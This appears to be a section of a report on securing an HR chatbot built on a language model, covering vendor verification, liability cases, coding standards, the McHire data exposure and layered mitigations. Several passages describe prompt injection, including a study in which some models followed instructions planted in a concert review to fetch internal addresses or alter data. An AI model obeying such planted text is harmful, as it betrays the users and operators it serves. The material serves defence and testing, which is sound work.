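A customer who sees only individual answers cannot detect a breach of either condition. In mid-2024, an audit cited by Zhou and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Their customers were not getting quite the model they had been offered, though this does not prove deceit, since a provider may have compressed the model to save computing power.

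The audit was possible because anyone can download Llama and compare outputs. With a closed model, a customer can only compare today's outputs with earlier ones. The invented company could put the same 200 leave questions to its chatbot every week. A fall from 95% to 88% correct would be unlikely to be chance, and the company could ask the vendor what had changed. The test would miss a change that affected only a few answers, and it would not show whether the bill was correct.

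The ten stronger methods, which use cryptography or hardware to guard against a dishonest provider, all need that provider's cooperation. Some are also far too slow, such as one that took about five minutes per token. A more practical option is secure hardware that shields data from the operator and can prove which software it is running. In one test, it slowed most requests by less than 7%. A customer cannot switch this on, but a contract could require it. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws and found no requirement that customers be able to verify which model processed a request.

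Deletion is even harder to verify, because no method that customers can use on their own would show whether a provider still had a copy of a question. It is safer to send less data. For example, the application can replace the name "Jonas" with a placeholder before the text leaves the company and put the name back into the answer. The rest of the question may still identify the employee, for example if it mentions a rare illness.

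Some providers save computing power by reusing stored work on earlier prompts. A 2024 audit of 17 providers found that eight did this and that seven of those shared the stored work between customers. Differences in response time could then help one customer guess another's prompts. The company can ask for a contract term that keeps its stored work separate from other customers'.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

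Contracts can prevent harm indirectly by giving suppliers a reason to be careful, but they cannot stop the chatbot from sending a particular message. If it shows an employee's salary to a colleague, access control has failed, and an indemnity only determines who pays afterwards.

Suppose a leak would cost the company €1 million, and the vendor could make a €20,000 repair that cuts the chance of a leak this year from 5% to 1%. The repair is worth making because it would avoid an expected loss of 0.04 × €1,000,000 = €40,000. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at the annual fee of €60,000, the vendor avoids an expected loss of only €2,400 and has little financial reason to act. If the same flaw exposed ten customers to separate leaks, the vendor would avoid an expected loss of €24,000 and should make the repair. The company therefore most needs a higher cap for data breaches when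 its vendor has few customers.

The company will often have to pay a claim first and recover the money from its supplier later. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a bereavement discount, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling.

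The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to an employer. The passenger had dealt with the airline, so a contract between the airline and a software supplier would not have affected the claim. The employee in Dublin would likewise claim against her employer, which could then try to recover its loss from the vendor.

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be directly liable to the people its software affects. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated against job applicants by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but it did accept that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers using its tools, because they had plausibly delegated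 to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported this theory, which could greatly expand AI vendors' liability.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday then argued that federal age law does not protect applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, but HR Dive reports that the judge refused to dismiss the claims. In June 2026, People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported that newer claims under California law could also go ahead.

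These rulings decide which claims may proceed, not whether the software discriminated. In April 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence, and AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* reported no settlement or trial date.

In Europe, the GDPR already allows direct claims over personal data. An employee harmed by a breach of its rules can claim compensation from her employer, or from the vendor if the vendor broke its own duties as a processor or ignored the employer's instructions. If both are responsible, she can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. The €60,000 cap would not limit her claim against the vendor, because she never agreed to it.

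## Which failures do coding standards prevent?

A vendor that would have to pay for a leak still needs programmers who know how to avoid one. A coding standard is a set of written rules for building software. At the invented company, one rule might be "Every function that returns a personnel record first checks that the logged-in user may see it."

Written rules achieve little unless someone enforces them. Companies usually do this in three ways:

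- Code review: a second programmer reads each change before it becomes part of the product. She might ask why a function accepts an employee number it doesn't need.
- Automated checks: a program scans the code after every change and blocks the change if it finds, say, a password. It can easily miss a forgotten permission check, because the code that is there looks normal.
- Tests before release: test software logs in as Jonas, requests a colleague's leave balance and expects a refusal. This would reveal the forgotten check.

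The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* describes a code review for LLM applications. On request, the university's security team meets the application's senior developers and asks, for example, which unauthorised actions they test for before each release and who reads the logs. The questions only guide the discussion, but they help developers comply with two of the university's security standards.

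### Treating the model's output as untrusted

Programmers have long treated what visitors type into web forms as untrusted, so their code checks it before using it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance, extends this rule to language models. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to check its output before other software acts on it. The output may contain an ordinary mistake or follow an instruction hidden in a brochure, and the code can't distinguish between the two.

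In one version of the chatbot, when an employee asks how many days of leave she has left, the model writes a query to the leave database and the application runs it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running model-written queries directly.

In the other version, the model can only pick a function called "leave balance" and fill in a year. The code checks that the function is on its list and that the year is last year, this year or next year. The server adds the employee number from the login. A programmer has already written the query:

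`SELECT days_left FROM leave WHERE employee = ? AND year = ?`

This is a parameterised query: the database puts the checked values in place of the question marks and never interprets them as commands.

| Possible error | The model writes the query | The model picks a function |
|---|---|---|
| The query returns a colleague's record | Yes, unless the database's own rules prevent it | Only through a programmer's mistake |
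| The query changes or deletes records | Yes, if the chatbot's database account may do so | No, because this function only reads |
| The query is so large that it slows the database down | Yes | Unlikely, because it looks up one balance |
| The query fetches the yearly entitlement instead of the days left | Yes, and perhaps only for some wordings | Only through a programmer's mistake, which would affect everyone |
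| The model picks the wrong year | Yes | Yes, if the year is one of the three allowed |
| The chatbot cannot answer a question nobody foresaw | Less often | Often |

The second version is also much easier to test because the function accepts only three years. Developers can try all three for a few test employees, but they could never try every query a model might write.

Parameterised queries do not protect the first version, because the model writes the command itself. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) therefore recommend further restrictions wherever a model has to write queries. The database account should have read-only access, and the code should check the structure of each query and allow only certain tables. This might be worth the trouble for an HR analyst who needs new statistics every week, but a fixed function is simpler and safer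 for leave balances.

### Other rules and the reasons for them

The system prompt should contain no passwords or other secrets, because users may be able to extract it. If the chatbot needs a password to reach the leave database, the code can fetch the password from protected storage when it opens the connection, without passing it to the model.

The application should also encode the model's answers before displaying them. A browser can run program code that it finds in a web page, so code in an answer could run with the rights of whoever opens it. Encoding converts special characters so that the browser shows the code as plain text instead of running it. Saved conversations need the same treatment, because an HR officer who reviews an old chat probably has more rights than the employee who wrote it, which makes her browser a more valuable target.

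Limits on cost and repetition protect against faults as well as attackers. Suppose a programming error makes the application call the model once a second, at one cent per call, from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning. The bill would be €2,232. With a limit of ten calls per message, the same error would cost ten cents per message. Limits on lookups also slow anyone who tries to collect many people's records one at a time.

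The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompts, outputs and tool calls so that staff can spot unusual activity. But programmers read technical logs whenever something breaks, and they have no reason to see who asked about sick pay. The company can limit the technical log to a request number, the function called, the time and whether the call worked. It can keep the conversation in a separate store with restricted access, under the same request number.

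Developers should rerun all the tests when the model or the system prompt changes, even if nobody has touched the rest of the code.

Coding standards should apply whether a person or a language model wrote the code. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) make no distinction between the two and assume that all source code should be checked for vulnerabilities before use.

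### Can developers rely on newer models to refuse?

In an August 2026 study, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight well-known web vulnerabilities that can reappear when a language model connects users to other software. Five had already appeared in research or public reports, and they constructed the other three by analogy. In one reported case, a chatbot looked up orders by number without checking whose they were, and gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. The researchers conclude that the model usually gives attackers a new route to software that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the vulnerability.

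They tested one of the eight, server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to contact an internal address that the outsider cannot reach. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket application with a chatbot that could fetch any web address, and deliberately left all checks out of the code. Each of the seven models faced four types of attack through the chat window, with ten attempts per type. In a fifth type, the attack was in a concert review that the chatbot read while answering an innocent user.

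The researchers also wrote a stricter system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt stopped every typed attack on all seven models. The table shows how many of the other attacks succeeded.

| Model | Typed attacks, basic prompt (of 40) | Planted review, basic prompt (of 10) | Planted review, strict prompt (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
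| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect records of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't justify leaving out the checks, even though models released since these tests in April 2026 may do as well or better. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also a recent flagship model, carried out all ten requests of one type, making unauthorised changes to data. The stricter prompt protected GPT-oss from the planted review but made Llama more vulnerable to it.

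Ten refusals are also weak evidence. A model that complied with 20% of attempts would still refuse ten independent attempts in a row about 11% of the time. These attempts were not independent, because each set of ten took place in one conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the conversation went on. The researchers also did not tailor their attacks to the models that refused.

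Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application's code build each address itself from a checked event number. They did not measure how well this works, but the reasoning is sound. If the model can supply only an event number, it cannot send the server to an internal address, whichever of the seven models the application uses.

### The McHire case

McHire is a recruitment website used by about 90% of McDonald's franchisees. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the software company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and the shifts they can work. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site, as they describe in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

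They found two faults. An old test account had "123456" as both its username and its password. Once logged in, they found that the site returned an applicant's record when given its number, without checking whether the account was allowed to see it. Programmers call this missing check an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

In *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai confirms both faults and takes responsibility for them. The company says it should have closed the account, which nobody had logged in to since 2019. Its penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, had missed the faulty record function.

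The two sources disagree on how many people were at risk. Carroll and Curry write that the faults gave access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Their test application was numbered just above 64 million, which probably explains the figure. Paradox.ai replies that most of the chat records were not linked to a candidate and contained no personal data, so the number of people may be much lower. It also says that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of them with personal data, and that no other outsider used the account.

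Carroll and Curry reported the faults on the evening of 30 June, and the password stopped working less than two hours later. Paradox.ai says it fixed everything within a few hours, but it did not tell the researchers until the following evening. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said it had ordered Paradox.ai to fix the problem immediately.

The exposure came through the website that restaurant managers use, so no change to the model would have prevented it. The researchers had first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot was limited to prepared replies.

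An ordinary coding rule that every record function must check the user's rights, together with a test using accounts from two restaurants, should have revealed the IDOR. Paradox.ai had tightened its password rules over the years but never applied the new rules to the old test account. At the invented company, the same two faults could expose every employee's sick leave even if the chatbot worked correctly.

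### Four current standards

A company can base its rules on published guidance. OWASP publishes a short list of risks, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and a longer set of testable requirements, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). NIST's SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, extends NIST's general framework for secure software to cover AI. The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, which builds on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

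| Standard | Scope | Status | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten main risks, with attack scenarios and remedies | 2026 edition, published in August | No |
| OWASP AISVS | 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters and three levels | Version 1.0 | No, but a contract can refer to it |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Developing AI models and building them into software, but not running the finished system | Final since July 2024; the general framework is under revision | Voluntary for companies |
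| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles, from design to disposal | Adopted in December 2025 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |

For the 2026 edition of the Top 10, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents for the first time. Prompt injection is still first and disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, rights or independence than it needs, is third. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* confirms. The central rule is no less important, because unchecked output can also lead to harmful tool calls, and OWASP may count some of those as excessive agency.

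The AISVS is more useful to a programmer because a tester can check each requirement. OWASP recommends level 2 for systems that process personal data, which would include the HR chatbot. It also suggests using the requirements in code reviews and when choosing vendors. In a January 2026 draft, OWASP already placed the rule about untrusted output in level 1, the minimum for every AI system.

A company that followed only the AISVS could still repeat some of McHire's mistakes. In a preface written before the final version, OWASP limits the standard to risks specific to AI. An old test account with a weak password is a general security problem, for which OWASP has a separate standard for web applications. Booth and colleagues similarly say that readers should use the NIST guidance only together with the general framework, and that it is a starting point rather than a checklist.

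The ETSI standard covers the longest period, including maintenance and the disposal of data and models. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but neither that deadline nor the standard's compulsory-sounding wording obliges companies to follow it. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no related EU directive or regulation. The invented company could make any of the four binding on its vendor by naming the version and the requirements in the contract.

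### Is there evidence that standards reduce incidents?

No study seems to compare incidents at organisations that follow one of these four standards with incidents elsewhere. Such a study would be difficult because three of the four standards are less than a year old in their present form, many incidents never become public, and careful companies are more likely to adopt a standard. OWASP's incident data help to show which failures matter, but not how many its advice has prevented.

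The McHire case shows the risk of relying on certificates. In February 2019, Paradox.ai announced that it had passed audits for two general security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (Krebs on Security, 2025). The test account was last used that year but stayed open for another six. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time of the audit, and that this has since changed.

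In June 2025, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's own device stole hundreds of passwords. They included a seven-digit password that he had at one point used for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked. Nobody knows how many faults audits led Paradox.ai to fix, so we can't conclude from this one vendor's problems that audits are useless.

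The evidence for individual rules is better because anyone can see how they work and test them. If a query has a fixed structure and the database treats every value as data, nothing the model outputs can turn that query into a command to delete records. The company can also check whether its vendor follows the rule on permissions by logging in with one test account and trying to open a different account's leave record.

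## How can an organisation choose and combine mitigations?

A query with a fixed structure cannot delete records, but it can still look up the wrong year. Every mitigation has limits like this, so the invented company has to decide which ones to use for which failures. It can do so in six steps:

1. List the failures that this application could cause, with the possible causes of each.
2. Discard the mitigations that the company has no power to apply.
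3. Match the remaining mitigations to the causes.
4. Estimate how much risk remains.
5. Test the finished application.
6. Name an owner for each mitigation.

Discarding comes early because it saves work. A company that rents its model, for example, gains nothing by comparing training methods.

### The missing link between threats and mitigations

*The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from KU Leuven, recommends matching mitigations to causes and discarding infeasible ones before ranking the rest. It builds on the LINDDUN-based method that Liao and colleagues used to find privacy threats in an HR chatbot. Bellemans and colleagues argue that researchers now know a lot about threats and mitigations, but little about which mitigations address which threats. They describe three gaps in current guidance, again using an HR chatbot as the example.

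One gap is that the guidance is too coarse, usually recommending mitigations for a broad type of threat, such as data disclosure. For example, a chatbot might tell a colleague that Jonas is ill because the application fetched his record, or because the model made the illness up. LINDDUN classifies both as disclosure, but access control helps only if there is a record to protect. The most detailed earlier method, by Al-Momani and colleagues, starts from causes. But one question in its flowcharts is whether the system needs all the personal details it uses, which assumes that someone collected them on purpose.

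Another gap is that many mitigations assume conditions that don't hold for language models. A screen where employees can correct their data works only if the data are stored as a record. Adding noise during training, so that the model memorises less about individuals, is possible only if the organisation controls the training. Catalogues of mitigations rarely state such conditions, and their coverage is uneven. One well-known catalogue has 59 designs for processes, such as informing people, and only 19 for protecting the data themselves, although most research on privacy in generative AI concerns leaks.

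The organisation still has to decide which mitigations to apply first. Al-Momani and colleagues suggest first collecting less data, then separating it, then making it less precise, and only then hiding it, for example by encrypting it. This order puts options that barely affect usefulness before expensive ones. It doesn't help with data that nobody collected, or with a chatbot that pushes an employee towards a decision.

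Al-Momani and colleagues later tried three published selection methods, including their own, on the design of a robotaxi service and found none of them adequate. The methods produced lists of suitable technologies but gave little help in choosing among them. They also treated each threat separately, although one technology can affect several threats or create a new one.

From the three gaps, Bellemans and colleagues derive four recommendations for future guidance:

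- Select mitigations by the cause of a threat, not by its broad type.
- State the conditions under which each mitigation works, including who has to control the training data, the weights or the prompts, and how much usefulness it costs. If no adequate mitigation exists, say so.
- Remove infeasible options before ranking the rest, count the costs particular to generative AI, and treat invented content and influence on people separately.
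- Fit the guidance into methods that engineers already use, and keep it up to date.

The researchers sketch a method that would follow these recommendations, but they have not built or tested it. A single company has an easier task because it needs to cover only the causes in its own application. It also needs to limit how finely it divides those causes. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a testing framework from the Singapore government's technology agency, recommends separating two risks only if they call for different mitigations. Under this rule, "the model misread the policy" and "the policy is out of date" should be separate entries, because a better model would fix only the misreading.

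### Personal data that the chatbot invents

Suppose a colleague asks the chatbot why Jonas left a project, and it falsely replies that he had received a formal warning. Bellemans and colleagues cite a similar case in which ChatGPT falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment.

The chatbot's false claim about a warning is the hardest problem in the paper. Jonas can't fix it by asking HR to correct his record, because the record is already correct. Deleting the answer won't stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, since the model generates each answer afresh and may produce a similar sentence later. If the claim came from something the model learned in training, developers generally cannot remove just that item from the weights. Collecting less data doesn't help either, because the warning was never in the data.

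Bellemans and colleagues expect that future guidance will need a separate goal of preventing or containing invented personal data, but they don't say how to achieve it. An HR chatbot has an advantage over a general assistant here, because it rarely needs to write freely about named people. The company could combine three measures:

- The application answers questions about a person only from a record that the user may see, and puts the values into a fixed sentence. If there is no such record, it displays a standard reply that the model did not write.
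- Ordinary code looks for employees' names in every other answer and holds back any answer with a name that was not in the documents supplied. This would also block some harmless answers, for instance if the model gets the name of a payroll contact slightly wrong.
- If an invented claim gets through, HR marks it as false in the conversation log and tells the person who read it. The log is the one place where the claim is stored, and the reader is the person most likely to spread it.

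The name check would miss "your teammate on the Dublin project", which identifies Jonas without naming him. The company should record this as a remaining risk instead of listing "right to correction" as the mitigation.

### Three requests, from cause to owner

The table applies the procedure to three messages. An employee in Dublin asks whether she can carry over unused leave, another types "Book me off next Friday", and a third asks "Why is Jonas away?"

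| Request | Cause of a failure | Mitigation | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy question | The search returns the German policy | Filter documents by the country in the login | Ask from an Irish and a German test account | Application developer |
| Policy question | The Irish policy is out of date | A review date for every policy | Compare the policy with current law | HR expert for Ireland |
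| Policy question | The model misreads the right policy | Show the passage next to the answer; check a sample | Compare 200 answers with an expert's | HR expert for Ireland |
| Leave request | "Next Friday" has two meanings | Clarifying question | Ask on different weekdays, in English and German | Application developer |
| Leave request | The model enters the wrong date | Confirmation that code writes from the stored request | Change the date in a trial and count who notices | HR manager for leave |
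| Leave request | A hidden instruction triggers the request | No tools while the model reads uploads; confirmation | Upload a brochure with a harmless planted instruction | IT security officer |
| Question about a colleague | The application fetches his sick-leave record | Access control; a calendar that returns only dates | Log in as a colleague and ask | Database administrator |
| Question about a colleague | The model guesses a reason | Standard reply when there is no permitted record | Ask about invented absences and count the guesses | Application developer |

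No mitigation in the table helps with all three requests. Access control does not help with the question about the Irish carry-over rule, and a confirmation step does not help when someone asks about Jonas, because there is no action to confirm.

The last two rows also show that one mitigation can leave another failure possible. Access control keeps Jonas's record away from the model, but the model may then guess and answer "He is on sick leave". The colleague cannot tell this guess from a leak, and it might be right. The company therefore needs the standard reply as well as access control.

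The way to estimate remaining risk depends on the type of request. For policy questions, HR can count errors in a sample. If 4 of 200 answers are wrong and employees ask 3,000 such questions a month, they will get about 60 wrong answers a month. For questions about colleagues, a count of past leaks is misleading, because there may be none for a year until someone sets a permission wrongly and exposes every record at once. The company should instead ask how many records a single mistake could expose and how soon anyone would notice. Leave requests pass through several mitigations in turn, so estimating their remaining risk takes a short calculation.

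### How much do several layers catch?

Suppose, as an illustration, that the chatbot would take 50 wrong actions a month without any mitigation, most of them requests for leave on the wrong dates.

| Mitigation | Share of remaining errors it stops | Wrong actions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Clarifying questions | 50% | 25 |
| Confirmation by the employee | 60% | 10 |
| Staff review, if reviewers have independent information | 50% | 5 |
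| Staff review, if reviewers see the employee's misleading summary | 10% | 9 |

If there are *N* wrong actions and layer *i* stops a share *cᵢ* of those that reach it, *N*(1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃) remain after three layers. When reviewers have good information, 50 wrong actions fall to 50 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.

The last row shows two layers that share a cause of failure. Suppose the developers let the model write the summary, and it gives the date as 14 August when the stored request has 7 August. The employee approves it because the date looks right. A reviewer who sees only that summary will approve it for the same reason.

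The company might add a second reviewer who sees the same screen. If he also catches 10% of the remaining wrong actions, their number falls from 9 to about 8. Showing the first reviewer the employee's own words and the stored dates would reduce it to 5, without doubling the staff time. Fixing a shared cause of missed errors can therefore help more than adding another mitigation.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose employees miss 40% of the 25 wrong requests that reach them, and a reviewer given all 25 misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the requests, which is 5. If the reviewer misses every request that the employees missed, 40% get through, which is 10. This is the worst case, because the share that both miss cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. A result of 9 is close to it, even though the reviewer catches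 half of all errors when tested alone. The company should therefore measure her catch rate on wrong requests that employees have already approved.

Checks on policy answers can also fail from a shared cause. If the Irish leave policy is out of date, the chatbot still answers from it, the citation links to it, and the reviewer checks the answer against it. HR may even have written the test questions from it. The wrong answer then passes every check, and the employee loses her leave. Payroll's record of the days people actually carried over would be a more independent source.

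### What published guidance adds

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the guide *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* in November 2025. Evasion attacks, such as prompt injection, manipulate a model while it is in use. According to *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025), the guide is for developers and IT managers who use a ready-made model. It combines technical measures, such as filters and user confirmation, with organisational ones, such as training, and includes a checklist and worked cases.

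The BSI also suggests a baseline to start from. Hussain, in *BSI*, a summary on the blog of the IT company ayedo, names three measures in it:

- Reduce the actions that the model can trigger to the minimum.
- Label what the model generates, and make the basis of its decisions traceable.
- Use structured prompts, which separate instructions from data.

Reducing the actions the HR chatbot can take is the most valuable of these measures because it limits the damage even after an attack succeeds, whereas structured prompts only make an attack less likely to succeed. Traceable sources would help reviewers with both attacks and ordinary errors. But the baseline is meant to counter attacks, so it does little about problems such as an ambiguous date.

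The BSI acknowledges the limits of its guide. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes it as writing that there is "no single bullet proof solution". Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) adds that the BSI checked whether its countermeasures already exist in tools or software libraries, and that their practical value depends strongly on the individual case. The check shows that a company can obtain these measures, but not how many attacks they stop.

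In May 2026 the BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, followed up with their joint *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. These principles include limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical decisions.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review that draws on 198 works and lists 47 mitigations. For each mitigation, it gives the stages of development or use where the mitigation applies, the related design choices and which of 11 attack strategies the mitigation weakens. It also works through four example systems, because many threats exist only in some of them. For example, attackers can take a model apart to learn how it works if it runs on a user's device, but not if it stays on a server.

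Adding one function to a chatbot can considerably change which mitigations are relevant, even if the model stays the same. In their review, Moia and colleagues define a chatbot as a system that may read databases but has no tools. Once the invented company's chatbot can file leave, it counts as an agent. The review finds additional threats for agents, including attackers who get the system to run commands.

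The mapping by Moia and colleagues is less helpful for ranking mitigations. They mark developer training as useful against all 11 attack strategies, and human approval of actions against only one, attacks that reach the model indirectly, for instance through a document. But a mark can mean anything from slight to complete protection, so a mitigation with many marks is not necessarily a strong one. They recommend several layers of defence, but say they have not determined how to assess the protection or the cost of a combination.

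### Estimating the risk of a whole attack

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) attempts part of that assessment for a healthcare assistant. The researchers draw each attack as a path of steps and rate how easy each step is. The rating comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors measure how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires and whether a user has to do something. The highest possible score is about 3.89. If an attacker can choose among several ways in, the easiest one determines the score, but if one step has to follow another, the harder one does.

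To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker must reach the model's input, for example through a stolen login or an infected computer, and then get the model to follow the planted text. With no defences, this attack path scores 3.89. Defending only against the planted text reduces the score to 2.22. Securing all five ways in reduces it to 1.62. Securing only one helps little, because the attacker can use another.

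Applying every mitigation, including human approval of important actions, also gives 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate such approval at the highest of their four cost levels, because it needs staff all the time, and rate limiting users' rights by role at level 2. They conclude that adding controls to a well-protected step brings little benefit, although approval may still be worth having as a last resort.

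This conclusion depends partly on the researchers' choice to count only the harder step, which resembles the worst case in the leave example, where the reviewer misses everything the employee missed. If two defences fail for unrelated reasons, the second does reduce the number of successful attacks. The scores also leave out logs and alarms, which don't make an attack harder but can shorten it, so a company that ranked mitigations by this score alone would give up its logs. All the figures are modelled. The researchers took ratings from comparable published flaws and judged how each defence would change them, without attacking a real system.

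In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of Google's Gemini assistants, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, then re-rated the threats as very low to medium on the assumption that a set of mitigations they proposed was in place. The lower ratings call for similar caution because they are the researchers' own judgement of how much harder attacks would become, not a test of the defences Google later deployed. The invented company makes the same kind of prediction when it lowers a rating in its risk register after adding a mitigation, and it should test that prediction.

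### Why test the finished application?

A test of the model alone cannot show that the search returns the German policy or that the calendar function includes the reason for an absence. Other parts of an application can also change how the model behaves. Goh and colleagues cite studies in which models became less safe after developers fine-tuned them on harmless data, added retrieval or made small changes to the system prompt. Other parts can also make the application safer. For example, a login may deter misuse that would otherwise reach the model.

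The framework by Goh and colleagues treats the application as a black box, so testers send prompts to the whole system through one interface, as a user would, and score only the responses. The safety score is the number of safe responses divided by the number of prompts. In a pilot with two public-facing chatbots, the team used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to the basic set. The tests revealed risks early enough for developers to address them before release. A language model worked best for recognising refusals, but the team advises checking any automatic judge like this against human ratings.

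They offer no general pass mark, because tolerable risk depends on the use, and they warn that "a perfect score does not imply zero risk". If an application passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. A poor score doesn't necessarily rule out a launch, because something outside the test, such as a login, may reduce the risk.

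The score also doesn't measure usefulness, since a chatbot that refused every question would get 100%. The company should therefore pair each forbidden request with a permitted one, such as the same question about Jonas's salary from a colleague and from his manager.

The invented company would have to go further than the Singapore pilot in two respects. The framework mainly covers written replies, but the chatbot can reply "Your leave is booked" while the database holds the wrong date, so testers also have to check the record. The framework's developers still planned to add longer conversations and several languages, so the company's testers also need German prompts and conversations in which the employee changes her mind.

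A black-box test shows that something failed, but not which layers miss the same errors. To find out, the company can give the same 50 planted errors to each layer separately and compare which ones each layer misses. If the employees in the trial and the reviewers miss the same 15 errors, the company should look for what those errors have in common before it adds another check.

### Delay, refusals and staff time

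Every layer takes time from people whose requests were fine. Suppose, again for illustration, that employees file 2,500 leave requests a month.

| Mitigation | Time per month | Wrong actions stopped | Time per wrong action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question for 500 requests, 1 minute each | 8 hours | 25 | 20 minutes |
| Confirmation of all 2,500 requests, 15 seconds each | 10 hours | 15 | 42 minutes |
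| Staff review of all 2,500 requests, 2 minutes each | 83 hours | 5 | 17 hours |

If a wrong date takes 40 minutes to correct, the clarifying question saves time, confirmation roughly breaks even, and reviewing every request takes more time than it saves. Confirmation is still worth keeping because it can also stop requests triggered by a hidden instruction, and because some wrong dates make an employee miss a flight. Approval fatigue is a reason not to add confirmation to harmless actions too. Reviewing only the unusual requests would take two and a half hours a month, so it would save time overall if it caught four errors in that month.

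Review also causes delay. An employee who asks on Thursday for Friday off cannot wait two working days for HR, so her manager's approval has to be enough.

Adding filters can block more harmless messages as well as more attacks. If three filters each block 1% of harmless messages, and they err independently, they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, between them. For 100,000 harmless messages a month, this means about 3,000 blocked messages. If each one leads to a five-minute call to HR, the calls take 250 hours a month. Filters that err on the same messages block fewer harmless ones, but they probably also miss the same attacks, in which case the company pays for three filters and gets little more protection than one would provide.

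Each mitigation needs an owner who tracks these costs as well as the errors. The owner should be one named person with the authority to change the mitigation, a record of its last test and a list of events that require a new test, such as a new model version, a new function or an office in another country. A component that several layers depend on needs an owner too. If the employee and the reviewer both rely on the summary screen, a programmer who shortens the text to fit a phone may weaken both checks, and the screen's owner has to know that before the change goes live.
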